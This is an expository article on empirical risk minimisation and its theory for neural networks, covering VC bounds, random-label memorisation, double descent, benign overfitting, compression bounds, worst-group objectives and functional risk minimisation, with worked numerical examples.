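# Empirical risk minimisation and function-space losses in neural network training

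## How networks are trained on averaged errors

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means using examples to choose their values. The usual method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which compares the network's output on each training example with the right answer, averages the errors, and changes the parameters to reduce that average. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the theory behind ERM from the late 1960s onwards. Some researchers now argue that comparing single outputs with single answers is wrong for large networks and varied data, and have proposed losses that compare whole functions or probability distributions instead. Judging those proposals requires knowing what ERM assumes, including assumptions that aren't obvious from its simple form.

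### Parameters, functions and outputs

A network's full list of parameters, $\theta$, defines a function $f_\theta$ that maps an input $x$ to an output $f_\theta(x)$. A straight line, $f(x)=\lambda x+\beta$, is a simple example. Its parameters are the two numbers $\lambda$ and $\beta$, the function is the entire line, and the output at $x=2$ is the height of the line there.

The lines $2x$ and $2.5x-1$ have different parameters and are different functions, but both give 4 at $x=2$, so a test at that input alone cannot separate them. Networks can also differ in their parameters and still be the same function, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the parameters but not the function. The distance between two networks' parameters is therefore an unreliable measure of how much their functions differ. In *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*,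 Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) trained an image network from three random starting points on 5,000 images. The three sets of parameters began far apart and moved further apart, while the three functions began almost identical, followed nearly the same path early in training, and separated only later.

### Loss, risk and empirical risk

A loss $L(y, f_\theta(x))$ is a number for the discrepancy between the label $y$ and the output. Suppose that examples come independently from some fixed distribution $P(x,y)$. The risk is the expected loss on a new example from that source:

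$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[L(y,f_\theta(x))\right].$$

This is the quantity worth minimising, and nobody can compute it, because $P$ is unknown. ERM puts the average over the $n$ training examples in its place:

$$\hat R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(y_i,f_\theta(x_i)).$$

Take three examples $(x,y)$: $(1,2)$, $(2,3)$ and $(3,7)$. The line $2x$ gives outputs 2, 4 and 6, so its errors are 0, 1 and 1 in size. The squares are also 0, 1 and 1, and the empirical risk under squared error is $2/3$. Two other lines do better, depending on the loss:

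| Line | Outputs | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x$ | 2, 4, 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| $2.5x-1$ | 1.5, 4, 6.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| $2.5x-0.5$ | 2, 4.5, 7 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

For the same three points, the straight line with the lowest average squared error is $2.5x-1$, and the one with the lowest average absolute error is $2.5x-0.5$. The quadratic $1.5x^2-3.5x+4$, which has one more parameter, passes through all three points, so its empirical risk is zero. At $x=4$ it predicts 14, while the least-squares line predicts 9, and the quadratic's zero empirical risk does not show which prediction is closer to the truth.

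Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* presents ERM as an induction principle, which assumes that the function with the lowest empirical risk has a risk close to the lowest available. For a function chosen in advance, the law of large numbers would justify expecting a low training average to carry over to new data. But training picks a function *because* its average was low. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen.

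Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is consistent if its risk converges to the lowest achievable risk as the data grow. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that this happens exactly when the largest gap between empirical risk and risk, across all candidate functions, shrinks to zero. This condition is called uniform convergence. Vapnik (1999) calls the result the "key theorem" in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*. It implies that any analysis of when ERM is consistent must be a worst-case analysis.

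For finite data the theory gives a bound. In two-class problems, with probability at least $1-\eta$, every candidate function satisfies

$$\text{risk} < \text{training error rate}+\sqrt{\frac{h\left(\ln(2n/h)+1\right)-\ln\eta}{n}}.$$

Here $h$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the candidate functions can label in every possible way. With $h=10$, $n=1{,}000$ and $\eta=0.05$, the square-root term is about 0.26, and with 100,000 examples it falls to about 0.03. But if $h$ is as large as $n$, the term is about 1.3, and the bound is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Vapnik pointed out that when there are few examples relative to $h$, even a perfect training score does not guarantee a low error rate on new data. ERM's guarantee therefore requires a limited set of functions or a great deal of data.

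### Why a loss is also a noise model

The choice of squared error can look like a matter of taste. Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, derives it from an assumption about how labels arise. Suppose that each label is the network's output plus Gaussian noise, $y=f_\theta(x)+\varepsilon$, and that the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ everywhere. Write $r_i$ for the error on example $i$, the label minus the output. The logarithm of the probability of the whole training set is then

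$$C-\frac{r_1^2+r_2^2+\dots+r_n^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $C$ is fixed by $n$ and $\sigma$ alone. Neither $C$ nor the divisor $2\sigma^2$ depends on $\theta$. The parameters that make the data most probable are therefore those with the smallest sum of squared errors. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, has a density proportional to $e^{-|\varepsilon|/b}$. The same steps then leave a sum of absolute errors. A classifier is simpler still. Its output is a categorical distribution, one probability per class, and the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class is the cross-entropy loss. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is 0.36 when the first is correct and 2.30 when the third is.

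Squared error can work even when noise is not Gaussian. Berzal also shows that the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of $y$ given $x$, and that for absolute error it is the median. Neither proof assumes Gaussian or Laplace noise. With unlimited data and a flexible enough function, squared error leads to the mean whatever the noise distribution. The noise model matters when data are limited, because it determines how much each example should count.

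Alet, Gehring and colleagues (2024) make this point with house prices in *Functional Risk Minimization*. Prices vary far more among large houses than among small ones, which contradicts the assumption of a single fixed $\sigma$. Training on a different loss may therefore give better predictions, even when they are tested on squared error. The three examples above can illustrate this if $x$ is a house's size, $y$ is its price, and the noise has standard deviation $cx$. Fitting a line through the origin, $y=\lambda x$, by ordinary least squares gives $\lambda=29/14\approx2.07$. The likelihood for this noise still compares outputs with labels, but it divides each squared error by $x^2$. This amounts to averaging the three prices per unit of size, and gives $\lambda\approx1.94$. Over repeated samples of houses of these sizes, both estimates are correct on average, but the first has variance $c^2/2$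 and the second $c^2/3$. The excess squared error on a new house is proportional to that variance, so the weighted loss makes it one third lower, even though the test itself is unweighted.

The same mismatch is more familiar in classification. Users often want few mistakes, but a tiny change in the parameters usually doesn't change the number of mistakes, so the derivative of that number is usually zero and can't guide training. Practitioners therefore train on cross-entropy and count the mistakes afterwards.

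### KL divergence and the loss of a language model

Once outputs are distributions, a measure of how far apart two distributions are becomes necessary. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Let $p$ be a fair coin and let $q$ be a model that gives heads a probability of 0.9. The KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)\approx0.51$. If the coin has the 0.9 bias and the model treats it as fair, the divergence is about 0.37. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. It is zero only when the two distributions match, and it is infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under $p$. *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory* (Shlens, 2014) explains the divergence through likelihood. Over many tosses of the fair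 coin, the biased model's log-likelihood falls behind the correct model's by an average of about 0.51 per toss.

The average cross-entropy loss of a model $q$ on labels drawn from $p$ is the entropy of $p$, a measure of its unpredictability, plus $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$. Training can reduce only the second term. For the coin, the average loss is $0.69+0.51=1.20$.

Language models learn in this way. Pre-training splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) write this as ERM with cross-entropy over a set of documents, though for the theory they score only the last token of each. They then split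 the risk as above, into an expected KL divergence from the true next-token distribution and a term that does not depend on the model. Text has more than one sensible continuation, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero.

One assumption of the classical theory does need adjusting. Neighbouring tokens are not independent examples, and their contexts overlap. Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, keep independence between whole sequences and allow dependence within each one, using an idealised source with a finite memory. Their bound on the gap between risk and empirical risk contains the factor

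$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau\, I(S;W)}{2NT}},$$

where $N$ sequences have $T$ tokens each, $I(S;W)$ measures how much information the trained model carries about its training data, and $\tau$ grows with the time that the source takes to forget its past. A source with four times the $\tau$ needs four times as many tokens for the same guarantee, other things equal. In their experiments on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, longer contexts could lower both training and test loss, but usually lowered the training loss more. The gap widened while prediction improved, so a growing gap is not by itself a sign of worse learning.

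### Three choices in a training objective

Any objective of this kind specifies what to compare, on which inputs, and how to combine the results. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) compares the network's output with the label on each training example and takes a plain average. The alternatives differ in which of these choices they change, and many confusions between the alternatives come from not keeping the choices separate.

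*A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2023) treats the average as one of many ways to summarise losses. Losses of 1, 1, 1 and 1 have the same mean as 0, 0, 0 and 4, but a user who fears rare disasters would not regard them as equal. Such a user might minimise the average of the worst few per cent instead, and a user with badly skewed data might prefer a median. Training examples can also be weighted unequally. Vapnik describes a digit-reading network that had a 5.1% error rate on postal data under plain empirical risk minimisation, while a method that weighted training examples by their closeness to the input in question had a 3.3% error rate. That method also limited the capacity of the functions, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the weights alone. All these approaches still compare outputs with labels.

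Function-space losses change the comparison itself. Benjamin and colleagues define the squared distance between two functions as

$$\|f-g\|^2=\mathbb{E}_x\left[|f(x)-g(x)|^2\right],$$

the average squared difference between their outputs over a distribution of inputs. On paper this closely resembles mean squared error. The difference is that $g$ is a function, available at every input, where a label exists only for the example it came with. One can therefore measure the distance on unlabelled data, and the choice of inputs becomes a real decision. Over the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the lines $2x$ and $2.5x-1$ have an average squared difference of $1/6$, and at $x=10$ alone it is 16. Another network, or an earlier copy of the same one, can serve as $g$. In functional risk minimisation, the framework that Alet and colleagues propose, the comparison is with functions that each fit one training example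 exactly.

Comparing distributions is different from comparing functions. With a distributional loss such as the histogram loss, the network predicts probabilities for a range of possible values of a number, and the loss compares them with a target distribution built from the label. This happens one input at a time, so it is still an output loss, but the output is a distribution instead of a single number. Training a network to match another model's predictions can involve both kinds of comparison, since it can compare two distributions at each input and two functions over many inputs.

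| Objective | Things compared | Inputs | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | output and label | training examples | plain average |
| Tail or median criteria | output and label | training examples | another summary of the losses |
| Function-space penalty | outputs of two functions | any chosen inputs, labelled or not | average, added to another loss |
| Matching another model | two predicted distributions | any inputs the other model can process | usually an average |
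| Distributional loss | predicted distribution and a target built from the label | training examples | plain average |

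## What over-parameterisation shows about empirical risk minimisation

The classical guarantee for empirical risk minimisation (ERM) requires a set of functions that is limited relative to the amount of data, and neural networks often don't meet this condition. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, collect the known results on the VC dimension of networks, which grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. Many successful networks are over-parameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. The bound in the previous section is above 1 for these networks, yet they often predict well.

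They also go against the theory's practical advice, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out. A small set of functions may contain no good one, while a large set contains many that fit the training data by luck. The advice is to restrict the set, or to add a penalty that grows with the capacity of the set a function belongs to, and to accept some training error in return. Training a very large network to zero error follows none of this advice.

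### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much standard image networks could memorise. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained again with the same settings. These are the results for a small Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 per training image:

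| Training labels | Random cropping and weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | both | 100% | 89.05% |
| True | neither | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | neither | 100% | 9.78% |

Weight decay penalises large parameters, and random cropping uses a slightly different part of each image every time. The network memorised 50,000 random labels, which took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true ones. It could also fit labels to images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

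The ability to fit random labels is almost exactly what the classical theory measures. The Rademacher complexity of a set of functions is, roughly, how well its best member matches random labels of +1 and −1, averaged over many draws. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the expected largest gap between risk and empirical risk lies between half this number and twice this number, apart from a small correction. The functions that such a network can represent do include some that fit the true training labels perfectly and do terribly on new images, so the problem isn't just loose mathematics. One could make such a function by adding a second batch of images with wrong labels to the training set.

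This does not count against ERM as an objective, because no method can predict random labels better than chance, which here is 10% test accuracy. The study's partly random data sets are more informative. As Zhang and colleagues raised the share of random labels, test error rose steadily towards chance, so the networks were still learning from the correct labels while they memorised the wrong ones. A method that resisted the wrong labels might have done better, but the study did not compare ERM with one.

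### Bounds that fail where learning succeeds

An obvious repair is to count only the functions that training is likely to reach, such as those whose parameters stay near their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether such bounds shrink as the data grow. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits from MNIST until 99% of the $m$ training examples were classified correctly by a fixed margin. Test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, but the bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$ because the parameters moved further from their starting values when there were more examples. At these rates, ten times as much data would cut the test error by nearly two thirds and make the bounds almost five times as large. These runs updated the network after every example, and the bounds scaled better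 with the amount of data when batches were larger.

They then built a case in which no bound of this type can work, and it is simple enough to follow by hand. Each label $y$ is +1 or −1, and each input has two parts. The informative part is $x_1=2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of squared length $1/m$. The other part, $x_2$, is random noise in $D$ dimensions with a squared length of about 32. A linear classifier that starts from zero and takes one gradient step for each example ends up with the weights

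$$w_1=2mu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i\,x_{2,i}.$$

On a new input, the informative part adds $4y$ to the output, and the noise adds a random number with a standard deviation of about $32\sqrt{m/D}$. With 1,000 noise dimensions per training example, this standard deviation is about 1, so mistakes are very rare. On a training input, the noise adds about $32y$ because $w_2$ contains that input's own noise vector, so the output is about $36y$.

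Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input, while keeping the labels, changes the output to about $4y-32y=-28y$, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed data set was as likely as the original, because noise and reversed noise are equally probable. Uniform convergence requires a small gap between risk and empirical risk for every function under consideration, on all but a small share of possible data sets. The excluded data sets must be the same for every function, so a different bad data set cannot be left out for each one. The resulting bound is close to 1 even if it covers only the functions that training would produce, all of which have a tiny test error.

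Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two spheres (radii 1 and 1.1) in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as the data grew, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, the network misclassified all the moved points. The argument covers only bounds that control the gap in both directions, and it does not rule out success with an explicit penalty such as weight decay.

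It also does not contradict Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem that ERM is consistent only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) accepts that uniform convergence is necessary for a whole learning problem to be learnable, but adds that it may still fail to explain why one algorithm generalises on one distribution, which is the situation with trained networks.

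### Error that falls, rises and falls again

Enlarging the set of functions a network can represent does not always increase test error, even past the size needed to fit the training data. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) plotted test error against the number of parameters and found a pattern they named double descent. Error falls, rises to a peak where the model can only just fit every training example, and then falls again, often below its earlier minimum.

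One experiment trained two-layer networks on 4,000 MNIST digits. With ten classes, that makes 40,000 output values to fit, and test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, which is only about 50 hidden units. Another experiment fitted 10,000 digits with random features, which amounts to training only the last layer of a network. With exactly 10,000 features the classifier was useless, but with many more it beat every smaller version. Random forests, which are averages of decision trees, had a similar error curve, so the effect isn't peculiar to neural networks.

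At the peak, essentially only one function fits the training points, so training can only arrive at that one. For example, the quadratic in the previous section is the only one through its three points. If the middle label rises from 3 to 4, the prediction at $x=4$ drops from 14 to 11, so a small error in one label becomes a larger error elsewhere. A bigger model can fit the same points in many ways, and training can find a smoother fit. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this by fitting ten points with 40 and with 4,000 random features. They compare the norms of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares, here adjusted for the number of features). The larger model's norm was about 159, against 695 for the smaller one, and its curve looked smoother.

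*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) extended this to modern image networks and to transformers for translation. It defines a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which the procedure reaches approximately zero training error. This depends on training time as well as model size, so a large network can pass through the peak during a single run, with test error falling, rising and falling again. More data can also raise test error by moving the peak towards the model in use. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000.

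The effect is strongest when some labels are wrong. When networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, test error plateaued instead of peaking, although CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, produced a peak without added noise. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reproduces the version that occurs during training, again on CIFAR-10 with deliberately wrong labels, over 4,000 passes through the data, far more than most practitioners would use. According to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the work by Nakkiran and colleagues, the effect occurs when training uses neither early stopping nor regularisation (measures such as weight decay that discourage complicated fits).

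Plain ERM performs badly near the peak, which is the closest thing to evidence against it in these experiments. But the known remedies are using a larger network, stopping training earlier or adding a penalty, and all of them still compare outputs with labels.

### How a perfect fit to noise can be harmless

Benign overfitting means fitting noisy training labels perfectly and still predicting well. Bartlett and colleagues explain why the usual bounds cannot account for it. Those bounds hold for any distribution of inputs, so they must also hold when the test inputs are the training inputs with fresh labels. In that case, a function that interpolates the training data returns the old labels, noise included, and its expected squared error exceeds the best possible by the variance of the noise, however many examples there are. A bound that covers this case can never fall below that amount, so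 a better explanation has to use some fact about how new inputs are distributed.

Suppose that three training labels are 2, 3 and 7. Each input has one useful feature, which always equals 1, and 10,000 tiny random features whose squares add up to 0.1. Infinitely many linear functions fit the three labels exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one whose weights have the smallest norm. That function gives the useful feature a weight of about

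$$\frac{2+3+7}{3+0.1}\approx3.87$$

and uses the tiny features to make up the differences of −1.87, −0.87 and 3.13. A new input has other random features, almost at right angles to those of the training inputs, so they typically move its prediction by only about 0.04. The function fits three scattered labels exactly and predicts roughly 3.87 for everything new, close to the average label of 4.

Bartlett and colleagues describe such functions as a simple component that does the predicting plus a spiky one that corrects the output at each training point and has almost no effect elsewhere. In the example, an explicit penalty of 0.1 times the squared weight would have put the same 0.1 in the denominator, so the useless features act as an implicit regulariser.

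For linear regression they can say when this works. Sort the independent directions in which the inputs vary by their variances $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, and let the first $k$ do the predicting. If the remaining directions are numerous and even enough, the cost of having fitted noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is at most of the order of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}\right).$$

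If there are $D$ remaining directions with equal variance, the second term in the brackets is $n/D$. For $n=1{,}000$, $k=10$ and $D=100{,}000$, the two terms are 0.01 each, and the noise does little damage. With $D=2{,}000$, the second term rises to 0.5. The noise therefore has to spread over far more directions than there are examples, so having slightly more parameters than examples isn't enough. The remaining directions must also have a small total variance, or they shrink the useful weights too much.

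Kernel smoothing, an old method with no parameters to train, shows the same thing. It predicts a weighted average of nearby labels. If the weights grow without limit as the distance goes to zero, the prediction passes through every training label, whatever the size of the neighbourhood. The size still determines how accurate the predictions are on new data, and with the right size the error shrinks at the best attainable rate for smooth functions. Training error can't be used to choose the size because it is zero for all of them.

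The proofs cover linear models, kernel methods and networks that stay close to linear during training. For deep networks in general, the simple-plus-spiky picture is a conjecture. Nagarajan and Kolter make a very similar conjecture, that gradient descent finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has microscopic fluctuations around the training data.

### What follows about the objective

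These results support the claim that classical theory does not explain why ERM works so well for large networks. They do not show that ERM is a poor objective, since the networks in these experiments minimised an average output loss and many of them did well. Showing that would require training the same network on the same data with a different objective and getting better predictions.

Over-parameterisation does support a narrower criticism. Once many functions reach zero training loss, ERM does not distinguish between them, so something else determines which one training returns. Bartlett and colleagues give an example with non-negative weights. Ordinary gradient descent from zero on a linear function leads to the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. If we write each weight as a square, $\theta_i=u_i^2$, and start from tiny values, gradient descent leads to the fit with the smallest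 sum of weights, provided it converges to a perfect fit. The same data and loss can therefore produce different functions. An objective could specify which of these functions is better instead of leaving the choice to such details, and functional risk minimisation includes an account of how this might help generalisation. Whether it works better in practice has to be tested by experiment.

Some evidence suggests that additions to plain ERM can improve test accuracy substantially. In the ImageNet experiments of Zhang and colleagues, test accuracy was 77.84% with data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), weight decay and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), and 59.80% with none of them. Augmentation alone raised it to 72.95%, recovering about 13 of the 18 lost points. But augmentation changes the inputs over which the loss is averaged and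 still compares outputs with labels, so this gain does not particularly support comparing functions.

### Simplicity and compression

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disputes even the claim that existing theory fails, arguing that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity were the wrong tools and that better ones had been available for decades. Wilson uses the term "soft inductive bias" for allowing any function but preferring some to others, instead of restricting the set of functions. The example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that increases with the order of each term. This model recovers a straight line from points on it but also fits pure noise, so it reproduces benign overfitting without a neural network.

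The matching theorem gives each function $h$ in a countable set a prior weight $P(h)$, fixed before anyone sees the data. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function satisfies

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

The bound does not depend on the number of functions. If the prior favours short descriptions, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is at most about $C\ln2+2\ln C$ for a function that fits in a file of $C$ bits, so the guarantee depends on the compressed size of the trained model and not on its parameter count. With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits has a square-root term of about 0.26. Almost every random labelling of these examples with ten classes needs about 166,000 bits to write down, so a network that has memorised one cannot be compressed much below that size. The term is then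 about 1.07, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee. Rademacher complexity is the same in both cases because it is a property of the whole set of functions.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from single functions to distributions over functions, and replace $\ln(1/P(h))$ with a KL divergence from the prior. They can be surprisingly tight. Wilson cites a bound by Lotfi and colleagues (2022) that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%, with at least 95% probability. Later work by Lotfi and colleagues and by Finzi and colleagues (2025) adapted such bounds to language models, including some with billions of parameters. This required handling an unbounded loss and dependence between tokens. Kavian and colleagues approach the dependence through the memory of the source. Some of the newer bounds become tighter as models grow, because larger models can be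 more compressible after training.

Researchers still dispute how much this explains. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the classical theory has theorems linking the simplicity of a *set* of functions to generalisation, while recent accounts appeal to the simplicity of an individual function without such a theorem. Wilson's bound is a theorem about individual functions, so the objection seems too strong if it is meant to cover this bound. But the bound holds for any prior fixed in advance, including one that favours long descriptions, so it does not show that short descriptions are the useful ones for real images and text. That depends on the data.

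Another difficulty is that a bound based on a file's size applies only to the model stored in that file. If compression has changed the model's outputs, the original has no guarantee of its own. In the example with reversed noise, deleting $w_2$ leaves a classifier with very few parameters, no training errors and a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that no such bound extends to the classifier that training produced, and that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous for it too. Wilson's reply reasonably defends the theory's ability to certify good models, but it explains less completely why training finds them, and Wilson calls the stronger compression bias of larger models an open question. One clue is that gradient descent may not be essential. Chiang and colleagues (2022), whom Wilson cites, drew parameters at random until they found a network with low training loss, and such networks generalised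 about as well as trained ones.

### Training on each text once

Nearly all the experiments so far go through a small data set many times. Pre-training a language model on a very large collection of text is different if the model meets most passages only once. Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters before step $t$, and let $(x_t,y_t)$ be a fresh example. Because $\theta_t$ does not depend on that example,

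$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta L(y_t,f_{\theta_t}(x_t))\mid\theta_t\right]=\nabla R(\theta_t).$$

On average, then, each step follows the gradient of the risk, not the gradient of the average loss on a fixed training set. The loss on each example just before the update is also an unbiased estimate of the current risk. Neither is true on a second pass, because the parameters have already adapted to the example and its loss tends to underestimate the current risk.

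Strictly speaking, single-pass training doesn't minimise a fixed empirical risk, and worries about interpolation have little bearing on it. Wilson notes that many large language models are not over-parameterised. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale. Models can still memorise text that is duplicated in the training data, or a small set of examples that developers train them on repeatedly after pre-training. A finite supply of text also limits how low the risk gets, because it limits the number of useful training steps.

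### Changing how the losses are combined

Other proposals keep output losses but replace the plain average. Holland and Tanabe point out that the model with the best average performance can be far from the best for under-represented groups. If the groups are known, one can minimise the average loss of the worst-performing group. For unknown groups, *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) suggests guarding against the worst case over all subsets of a given size. This leads to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the highest losses, for example the top 10%.

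For a restricted model, the choice between minimising the average loss and minimising the worst group's loss makes a large difference. Suppose nine examples have the label 0, one has the label 10, and the model must give the same output for all ten. Minimising the average squared error gives an output of 1, which leaves the tenth example with a loss of 81. Treating the tenth example as its own group and minimising the worse group's loss gives an output of 5, with a loss of 25 on every example.

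A network that can tell the examples apart outputs 0 for the nine and 10 for the one, and the conflict is gone. More generally, if no loss $\ell_i$ can be negative and some parameter setting brings them all to zero, then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i=0\iff\max_i\ell_i=0\iff\ell_1=\dots=\ell_n=0.$$

The average and the maximum therefore have exactly the same minimisers. Worst-group loss and CVaR always lie between the average and the maximum, so they have the same minimisers too. (The median does not, because it is already zero once more than half of the losses are.)

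Objectives that share a set of minimisers can still lead training to different members of that set, but in linear models they can all lead to the same one. Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent from zero produces only weights that are linear combinations of the training inputs, and that exactly one such combination fits all the labels if the inputs are linearly independent. This holds even if training gives some examples more weight or updates only on the worst-fit one, so all these objectives produce the same function if training reaches a perfect fit. The equivalence is less exact with cross-entropy, because no finite parameters bring that loss to zero, and different objectives may approach zero through different functions.

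Liu and colleagues prove a uniform convergence guarantee that covers CVaR and many other criteria at once. Like the classical bound, it contains a Rademacher complexity, so it is just as vacuous for a network that can fit any labels.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary and worst-group training on image and language networks. Both methods fitted every group in the training data almost perfectly but did poorly on some groups in the test data. The networks generalised poorly within those groups, and combining the training losses differently could not fix that because the losses were already near zero. Worst-group training did much better with a stronger parameter penalty than usual or with early stopping, which raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points across three tasks. Both measures keep the training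 losses above zero, so lowering one group's loss can raise another's, and the choice of objective matters again.

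## A noise model that gives every example its own function

When a network's output differs from a label, ordinary squared error treats the label as the output plus noise. Functional risk minimisation (FRM) rests on a different account of the mismatch, which Alet and colleagues call a functional generative model (FGM). Each example $(x_i,y_i)$ has its own unseen parameter setting $\theta_i$, and the network with those parameters gives the label exactly:

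$$\theta_i\sim P(\theta),\qquad y_i=f_{\theta_i}(x_i).$$

The architecture is the same for every example, and only the parameter values differ. All the randomness comes from the draw of $\theta_i$, so the probability of a label at input $x$ is the share of parameter settings that produce that label there. Training still produces one parameter setting, $\theta^*$, which is used for all future predictions.

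FRM first appeared in Ferran Alet's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Learning inside the prediction function* (Alet i Puig, 2022). Alet argues that using a single function for all inputs can be too constraining, and presents FRM alongside tailoring, a method that adjusts a network to each input as part of making the prediction. Tailoring computes a separate function for each input to improve the prediction, whereas an FGM assumes that separate functions produced the data and does not require computing them at prediction time.

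### House prices and edges

Suppose a house of $x_i$ square metres sells for $y_i=\lambda_i x_i+\beta_i$. The price per square metre, $\lambda_i$, varies by neighbourhood, and $\beta_i$ covers fees and taxes, which vary by sale. If a house of 100 square metres sold for €330,000, the price per square metre could be €3,300 with no fees or taxes, or €3,200 with €10,000 in fees and taxes. Every other pair on the line $100\lambda+\beta=330{,}000$ also fits, so the area and sale price are not enough to determine which pair is correct.

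The variance of the price at a given size is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)=x^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\lambda)+2x\,\mathrm{Cov}(\lambda,\beta)+\mathrm{Var}(\beta).$$

If $\lambda$ has a standard deviation of €500, $\beta$ has one of €5,000, and the two are uncorrelated, prices have a standard deviation of about €25,500 at 50 square metres and €100,100 at 200. Ordinary squared error corresponds to a noise model in which these two standard deviations are equal. A linear FGM still requires the average price to be a straight line in $x$, and it can't make the variance highest for medium-sized houses, because the coefficient of $x^2$ in the variance is never negative.

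For images, an FGM treats noise as spatially structured. Alet and colleagues consider a small convolutional network that detects edges but places them slightly too far to the right. In an image 100 pixels high, moving a vertical line one pixel wide to the right by one pixel makes 200 pixels wrong, which gives the same squared error as flipping 200 scattered pixels. A modest change to the network's filters can explain the shifted line but not the scattered pixels, because the network applies the same filters at every position and so can't correct one pixel without also changing others with the same surroundings.

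Alet and colleagues looked for images with the same pixel error that needed very different changes in the network. The images that needed large changes contained salt-and-pepper noise, while those that needed small changes kept the original structure but had large blocks of lighter pixels. Changing a single threshold can lighten or darken a whole picture. The shifted line is a less clear example, because moving a sharp edge by a full pixel may require moving every weight in a filter to the next position.

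A noise model that gives every example its own function helps if real variation resembles the effect of small changes to the network's parameters. Changes in lighting and position plausibly do, since they alter many pixels together. Random noise from a camera sensor doesn't, and the ordinary pixel loss describes it more accurately.

### The argument from mixed data sets

Alet and colleagues also argue for FGMs from the way people assemble training data. In the past, developers might train a language model on Wikipedia and then adapt it to Shakespeare, which gave two similar functions with different parameters. Now they train one model on internet text that contains both. The texts are the same either way, so if a change of parameters described the difference between two data sets well, it should also describe the variation within one. Similarly, a data set of houses sold in Boston in 2020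 excludes other cities and years but still mixes neighbourhoods and months. When the input doesn't identify these groups, Alet and colleagues consider it least restrictive to let each example have its own function.

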